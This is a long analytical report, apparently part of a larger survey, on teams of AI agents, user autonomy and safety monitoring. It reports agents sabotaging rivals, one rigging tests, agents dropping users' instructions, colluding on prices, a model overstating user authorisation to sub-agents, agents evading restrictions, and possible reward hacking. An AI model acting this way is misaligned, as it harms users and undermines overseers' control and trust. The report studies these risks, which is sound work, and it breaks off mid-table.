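According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, peers by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and orchestrated teams by 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers. The number of failed tasks rises by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. It's unclear what the 17.2 represents, because the paper also reports that independent agents have no coordination failures, as they have nothing to coordinate. The amplification figure on its own does not predict how well teams do once the analysis accounts for their other features.

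Single agents lost track of earlier information, such as a fact or a requirement, in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Independent agents did so in 24.1% of cases and orchestrated teams in 8.3%, because the orchestrator compared the reports before combining them. An error like the missing wholesale price list in the small company's pricing job is therefore less likely when the orchestrator checks the agents' reports. However, extra channels between agents led to more coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job. These affected 1.8% of cases in orchestrated teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

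Larger teams also spend more of their effort coordinating. The study's fitted formula has the number of turns growing roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than triples the turns. A single agent took about seven turns per task, and the formula predicts 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, using two Google models. Teams using the weaker model did best with seven agents, while orchestrated teams using the stronger model gained little beyond five.

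A later paper on building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), finds that tokens per agent are lowest with about eight agents. This doesn't show that eight agents are better value than one, because the user pays for the total number of tokens, which keeps rising as the team grows.

Each Google trial covered only 4,800 tokens, or a few pages of text, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. Newer models with far larger token budgets might divide work better.

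### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described two much larger trials. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they shared a forum for coordinating and reviewing each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

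Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The coordinating agents found about 12.7 times as many flaws, but several things besides coordination contribute to the difference.

The team used 4.2 times as many tokens as the independent agents and found about three times as many flaws per token. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core folders to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. If only flaws in core code are counted, the team found about 1.5 times as many per token, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on that basis. A difference of that size could be luck, since only one run of each method was reported. However, the core-code figure understates how efficiently the team searched the core folders, because it counts all 27 million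 of the team's tokens, including those spent elsewhere.

The flaws outside the core folders are harder to interpret. The team's agents chose where to look, and a team might be good at making that choice. But independent agents with the same freedom might have found many of those flaws too. A fairer test would give the independent agents 27 million tokens and let them search anywhere, but Anthropic reports no such run.

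The team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with 12 appearing in both sets. The team therefore found more than half of the independent agents' flaws, and the independent agents added only nine that it had missed. Anthropic concludes that the methods largely complement each other, but the overlap was small mainly because the independent agents found so few flaws. They searched places chosen for them, while the team went wherever flaws seemed easiest to find.

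The choice of model made a large difference. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the same coordinating arrangement, the agents found 41 flaws, less than a sixth of Mythos Preview's total, although the two runs may have used different numbers of tokens.

The agents showed signs of teamwork, building their own tools and coming to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this sort of coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. But individual failures did little harm in this task, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the other agents' work.

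### Eighty agents building a game

Anthropic's second trial removed that advantage. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. In such a program, one agent's change can easily break another's.

Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes (pull requests) that ended up in the common version of the game. It also measured code sharing, which is high when agents work on files written mostly by others and near zero when every agent keeps to its own files. A group that cooperates well should score high on both measures.

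The five models performed very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worse as groups grew. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because the agents avoided each other. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the trial, combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files.

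The instructions mattered much less. Anthropic got similar results whether it simply told the agents to form teams, prescribed the teams, or appointed one agent as chief executive to hand out assignments. In the Google study, by contrast, structure had large effects on some tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent with a 12-hour budget can reorganise its work, while an agent with a few thousand tokens has to keep the structure it starts with.

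All the games were bad. They did not run at a speed people could follow, and players could barely understand the controls or learn the rules. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste and says they still need a lot of human direction on such projects. The problem could not be seen from the number of accepted changes, because agents can agree to merge code that makes a game worse. Agents can use a test suite to check whether their code runs, but the trial gave them no feedback on whether the games were fun.

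The trial also did not test a single agent with the same number of tokens. It shows that newer models interfere with each other less, but not whether 80 agents build a better game than one.

### Training a model to delegate

Since the ability to coordinate varies between models, developers can try to train it. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, did this for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results. It left the model behind the sub-agents unchanged, so that any improvement in the results reflected better delegation.

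The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot rewarded it early in training for running sub-agents in parallel, then shifted the reward towards completing the task. If the early reward had stayed in place, the orchestrator could have earned it by starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do, a simple case of reward hacking.

According to Moonshot, the trained model can direct up to 100 sub-agents and finish suitable jobs up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. A job that finishes sooner can still use more tokens in total.

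### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of agents' progress largely leaves out delegation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task has to be a single piece of work that nobody could trivially split, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like repairing a complicated program where each repair exposes the next fault, the kind of work that gave teams trouble in the Google study.

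Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). In March 2026, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year and already considered some of those forecasts much too conservative.

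The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

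In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It saw the model misread subtle instructions and focus on poorly chosen measures of success. In a note on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called that model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

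In November METR published new measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judgment lagged behind, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The bad fantasy games fit this pattern, and adding agents did not fix them.

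OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well its agents do the work its own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Results also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

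OpenAI's figures look low compared with METR's, which show a weaker model completing half of 12-hour tasks in March. Much of the gap is explained by the tasks: METR's are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a company's research depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of existing code. METR itself finds that agents do worse on messier work. OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide to what agents can finish unsupervised inside a company, though OpenAI is measuring its own product.

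OpenAI also reports that its agents now run for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. More than two thirds of its researchers have at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Much of the growth in what these agents do must come from running more of them for longer.

### How much of the growth comes from delegation

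Delegation explains very little of the growth in time horizons on work that is hard to split. Horizons more than doubled between two models released ten weeks apart, on tasks chosen partly because they are hard to divide. METR sometimes runs its tests in Claude Code or Codex, so sub-agents may have contributed a little. More copies of a model also help less than the four-agent calculation at the start of this section suggests, because extra attempts are useful mainly on tasks where the model's results are mixed. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

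Teamwork may help more when the work splits into separate parts. The 81% improvement on financial analysis is too large to dismiss, even with doubts about the budgets. In the flaw search, teamwork may have multiplied the findings by about 1.5 or had no effect, depending on how much of the remaining difference was luck. Its effect could be larger if the team's freedom to choose where to search was useful only because the agents coordinated. But replacing Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview in the same arrangement multiplied the findings by more than six. On present evidence, stronger models and more computation explain most of the gains from teams of agents, while organisation helps moderately on some tasks and hurts on others.

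Those comparisons hold cost fixed and leave out time, which delegation affects most. The 45 agents in the flaw search used about 600,000 tokens each, or 27 million in total. One agent working at the same pace would have needed 45 times as long to use that many. Teams can therefore produce work faster than humans can review it, even if they are no more capable than single agents.

The balance could also shift, because Sonnet 5 worked on shared files in a way that models from a few months earlier could not, and developers have begun to train models directly for delegation. The experimenters assembled the teams in all of these trials, so none of the trials measured what agents can do when they find each other without being asked, as OpenAI's test agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

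## Records of how much independence users give agents

In ordinary work, users rather than experimenters decide how much freedom agents have, and their choices determine how many actions go ahead without a person looking at them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a detailed study of those choices.

The study uses two sets of data. The first comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic can't link the API calls into sessions, so it assessed each one separately. To protect privacy, it had Claude, rather than people, classify the data, and it checked the classifications against internal data where it could.

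### Longer turns, but only at the extreme

A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout the study. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests the decline was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

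When an agent delegates, turn length is a poor measure of how much work it does, because sub-agents working in parallel shorten the turn. Claude Code runs up to 20 sub-agents at once by default. If all 20 worked throughout a 45-minute turn, they would do 15 hours of work.

Anthropic gives three reasons for concluding that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than users give them. First, the longest turns lengthened smoothly, but their length should have jumped with each new model if ability alone had driven the growth. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Third, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, but only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

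The comparison with METR is the weakest of these. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person. If an agent can do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, there may be no gap. The staff figures are better evidence because staff stepped in less and got better results, though a better model could have caused both. None of the three shows how much harm agents do when they have more independence. An agent that finishes a long task half the time might still be unsafe to leave unsupervised on that task.

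### Approving less and interrupting more

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval, where no action waits for their consent, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

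Anthropic's preferred interpretation is that experienced users have moved from approving commands to supervising the agent. They let it work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Oversight could also be declining because people who have seen hundreds of harmless commands stop checking, but then the interruption rate should have fallen.

The interruption rate doesn't show how often users stop an agent from doing something dangerous. When Anthropic examined 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented something dangerous, but the published list of reasons, which is incomplete, has no category for that.

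The interruption rate is also measured per turn, and an experienced user's turn may contain more actions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that an expert's prompt set off about 12 actions and a novice's about five. If the same were true of experienced and new users, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. Interruptions per action would then fall with experience, even though interruptions per turn rise. This is only suggestive, because the later study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

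Simpler explanations are also possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just reflect users discovering the setting.

Better data could separate the two readings:

- The interruption rate in auto-approved sessions alone, counted per action. If users are supervising, it should hold steady or rise with experience.
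- The time between an agent's mistake and the user's intervention, and whether any damage came first.
- How often users read the agent's changes before putting them to use.
- How often new and experienced users notice a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in the middle of an auto-approved run.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, according to figures Anthropic published in August. In the study of expertise, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Both results suggest that users focus on what the agent sets out to do, which fits a shift in attention better than a general loss of it. Neither shows that people who auto-approve watch what happens between the plan and the result.

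Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. That may well be right, and a later section covers an experiment in which people missed most of the dangerous commands. But a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most commands are safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer, for example, approves about 99% of the requests sent to it.

On the public API, some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks depend more on the agent stopping by itself, a safeguard that works only if the agent chooses to wait, as in the off-switch game. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt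 it, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

### From no checks to automated review

By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The February figures split users by experience and may have defined auto-approval differently, so comparing the two sets can't show whether the practice was growing.

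Almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line (49.5%) had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff also had a broad rule, which let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. Users with such rules nominally approve actions one at a time but see few of them.

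These habits are part of the case for automated action review. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it stopped charging individual and team users for the extra text the reviewing model processes. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules users have set, which restores some checks they had switched off.

The change doesn't reach everyone who was working without checks. A user who has pinned a default keeps it, and one who had chosen a different default may see a single prompt offering to switch. Many of the people behind the 25% may therefore have continued as before. Auto mode stayed optional in August for large organisations and for customers who reach Claude through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic planned to make it the default for them within about a month, but its October update still described the change for large organisations as upcoming.

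By the end of April, automated review covered most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed within OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked, so staff were interrupted three times instead of 720.

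Once automated review is the default, the share of sessions that run without a person's approval is a weaker measure of how much users trust agents, because many users never chose the setting. The share of users who switch to manual approval or turn the checks off would be more informative.

### How many agents people run at once

Figures on sub-agents are scarcer. The closest ones count how many agents a person runs in parallel, but those agents may be doing separate jobs with no delegation involved. *OpenAI shift to agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in the week ending 11 June 2026, 63.9% of individual Codex users and 67.4% of those in organisations never ran two agents at once. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 10.7% never ran two at once, and 28.6% ran five or more.

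Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* gives a higher figure for the same month. About half of Codex users ran more than one task at once on a given day, up from less than a third in mid-April. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of parallel work.

Buteau reports in *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile the total was 71 hours in a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock, and Vaughan notes that this had risen 88% since early April. In June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation still worked fewer hours than its people. By September they logged 3.1 workdays for each human workday, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and OpenAI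 gave a figure of 5.7 in November. OpenAI's staff have early access to its tools and strong reasons to use them, so their usage may show where other users are heading, but it is a poor guide to how the average customer works now.

In Anthropic's study of expertise, only 5% of Claude Code sessions were mainly about testing code or orchestrating other agents and automated pipelines. This figure excludes sessions in which an agent started sub-agents for some other purpose. It also excludes all non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent and there may be nobody for it to ask. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Both of its usage studies are therefore weakest on non-interactive use, where agents have the most independence.

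### What monitors find in ordinary use

Most agent actions in the February API sample appeared harmless. Agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the tool calls, and only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a team can usually test a change and undo it. Giving agents the same independence would be riskier in medicine or finance, which each made up at most a few percent of the calls. The sample covers only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a simulated one in a test.

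The most specific figures on unwanted behaviour come from developers' monitoring of their own staff's agents. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety testing, that in less than 0.01% of completions the model had started sub-agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. A completion is normally a single response, so one session contains many. Most of the cases involved earlier versions of the model. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave a figure for a narrower behaviour, preparing to launch agents with permission checks off.

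| Behaviour in Anthropic's internal use | Model | Rate below |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction to complete the user's task | Mythos Preview | 1 in 10,000 |
| Starting sub-agents with looser permissions than intended | Mythos Preview | 1 in 10,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | Mythos Preview, earlier versions | 1 in 500,000 |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Mythos Preview | 1 in 500,000 |
| Getting around a restriction to complete the user's task | Fable 5.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
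| Preparing to launch agents with checks off | Fable 5.1 | 1 in 100,000 |

The two rows about sub-agents cover different behaviours and give only upper limits, so they don't show a tenfold improvement. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did but may be slightly more likely to distort what the user wants when it instructs sub-agents. In one case, a sub-agent declined to post a review without the user's own instruction. The model then started another sub-agent and overstated what the user had authorised, but auto mode blocked the command.

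OpenAI's results are similar. Over about five months, its monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs and raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. It raised none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as sustained scheming.

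Rates this low can still produce many cases. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, or 40 actions. If each action takes one completion, a company whose 1,000 programmers each run five sessions a day would generate 200,000 completions a day. If one in 10,000 started a sub-agent with permissions that were too loose, there would be 20 cases a day, or 5,000 over 250 working days. The real number should be lower because one in 10,000 is an upper limit, but even a hundredth of that rate would produce 50 cases a year. Delegation concentrates the risk in single jobs. At the upper limit, the job described earlier, with 31 agents and 1,240 tool calls, would have about a 12% chance of at least one case, if the cases are independent.

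From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined customers' sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use, and they may not even show in which mode serious harm is more common, because Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 but three auto mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall (7.2 sessions per 100,000 against 6.3).

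All of these rates also depend on what a monitor recognises as a problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique from June, argues that monitoring a model's chain of thought misses reasoning that never appears in the text. It adds that the evaluating models come mostly from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic acknowledged in September that outside evaluators had caught recent incidents its own evaluations had missed, and that its automated audit had relatively little coverage of multi-agent scenarios.

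OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. When the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

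## Experiments on how agents behave in groups

Usage records rarely show how agents treat each other, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. These test two premises of the argument that safeguards are falling behind: agents that are safe alone may be unsafe in groups, and copies of one model tend to fail together. Anthropic staff or fellows ran many of the experiments, mostly on the company's Claude models.

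### Agents with incompatible instructions

In a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of one model worked on the same Python program. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language, so at most one could succeed, and didn't mention the other copies. It ran the trial 120 times per model and watched for four hours.

Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and planted malicious code. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types:

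- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
- Not settled: the conflict is still going on when the trial ends.

Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models also settled faster, mostly within two hours.

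The 98% figure describes only how the conflicts ended, and a lot could go wrong before then. In some runs, agents using Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. On a company's live website, customers would have noticed the damage long before the agents apologized. Anthropic counts these runs as truces but doesn't say how many there were. It also notes that more capable models can resort to force more quickly.

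Agents that agree to a truce can also override what their users wanted. In many runs the agents cleaned up and asked for a human to step in, which is probably the best outcome available. But in several Mythos 5 runs they held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

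The trial's main weakness is that Anthropic built the conflict into it and gave the agents administrator rights over the shared machine. An agent could not have disabled another's account under least privilege, which limits each agent to the permissions its task requires. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real use inspired the trial, but gives no figure for how often such conflicts occur.

### Copies that make the same choice

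Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building trial, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and they ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate, the agents chose the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same moment and lowered everyone's score.

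Agents that make the same choice can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Ten programs sending requests at that rate would reach 2.4 million in just over two hours, so it doesn't take many agents to cause this.

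The flooded queue is weaker evidence of conformity than the branch names. Each agent gains by sending more requests, whatever the others do, so a group of different models might have flooded the system too. Anthropic reports no comparison with mixed models or with people. Limiting how many requests each user can send is an old and simple remedy that works whether or not the agents think alike.

Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use because they will have different instructions, histories and underlying models. That seems right for agents run by unrelated users, but it is less convincing for 20 sub-agents that one orchestrator starts at the same moment with the same harness.

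### Price-fixing

Agents that think alike may also stop competing. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product at equal cost and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

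Matching prices do not prove collusion, though, because sellers with equal costs also end up charging the same price when they compete fiercely. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how high the price is, and Anthropic doesn't report that for the groups without a channel.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. The agents could communicate only through prices. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while a "short-sighted" one aimed for immediate profit.

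| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Agents can therefore collude without communicating, but this collusion is easily weakened by differences in their goals or information, or by adding a fifth seller. A difference in model size has little effect, because the larger model sets the price and the smaller one follows. Keppo and colleagues also found that agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid colluding.

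The harness also affects how agents behave. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost in such markets. Language-model agents that saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries and changed their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could miss this difference. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which small changes to the prompt's wording also considerably altered how far prices rose.

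All these markets are much simpler than real ones, and agents haven't been setting prices long enough to produce much public data. The closest field evidence is about older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that the software raised profit margins only where every local competitor used it.

### Whom agents believe

Anthropic tested whether an agent can spot a liar. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted informants each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Anthropic never told the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the lying rate rose, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally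 did better. But a real deceiver might choose to lie only when nobody else could check, and this trial did not test that case.

Groups can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a member who is right. In another trial, four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that were enough to show it was worse. Over 400 runs per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of runs, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

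Anthropic designed the shared facts to mislead, whereas in most real decisions shared facts probably point the right way. But the result still suggests a risk in delegation. If an orchestrator splits the evidence between sub-agents, the decisive fact can affect the decision only if a sub-agent reports it and the orchestrator believes it.

Making agents more sceptical of all their sources will help them catch more lies, but it will also lead them to dismiss more lone dissenters who are right.

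### The contact list that never existed

A group can also settle on a belief that no member has evidence for. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In 2025, while the agents were organising an event in San Francisco, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested that it held the contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had once existed and tried to recover it.

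According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, written by the organisers, all four agents searched for a mailing list for four days before accepting that it had never existed, even though people repeatedly told them so. One agent tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced one made up of the agents themselves and the helpdesk.

The department suggests several controls, including using a variety of models so that the agents do not share blind spots, but the false belief spread in this group even though it had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A more promising suggestion from the full report is to label each shared file with its creator and the evidence it was based on. The agents could then have seen that Sonnet made the file minutes after o3 asked for it. This is a single case with models that are now old, and AI Village says o3 invented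 things far more often than the other models.

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) studies the same effect under controlled conditions. Other agents in a discussion offer persuasive but false evidence about facts that can be checked, and the agent under test later recalls the false version. One proposed defence is to instruct the agent to settle on an answer from its own knowledge first and to justify any change. In the job-candidate trial, that instruction might have made the agents even less willing to listen to the agent with the decisive fact.

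### Organisations less ethical than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether safety carries over from one agent to a group. It compares a single agent with a team of agents running the same model on 12 tasks. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, such as a way for a bank to make higher profits from loans, in a situation where US regulators had taken action against a real company. The other two were programming jobs: a news recommender where false stories attract more views, and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

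With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A grading model scored each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7 using principles adapted from those Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of that gap arose because single agents refused more often and each refusal received the top score. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

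Shen and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 1.59, meaning that the averages differ by 1.59 times the typical spread of scores. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen single-agent proposal would score higher on ethics than a randomly chosen team proposal about 87% of the time.

Human raters also judged the single agents' proposals more ethical than the teams', but by a smaller margin. They rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. The difference in their ratings had a *d* of 0.87, half the 1.74 from the grading model's scores for the same proposals. At 0.87, a randomly chosen single-agent proposal would be rated more ethical than a randomly chosen team proposal about 73% of the time. The raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics.

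The agents' records suggest two causes. The first is that the work was divided. An agent assigned to produce financial projections did only that, and ethical limits tended to drop out when nobody had written them into an agent's task. A single agent handled the whole problem and always considered the ethics. The second is that objections had no effect. Agents that raised concerns by email got no response, and their colleagues then stopped including them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent approved it without comment, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

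Simply adding reviewers did not close the ethics gap between teams and single agents. The organisation's structure made little difference across 90 variations, and the choice of model mattered much more. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
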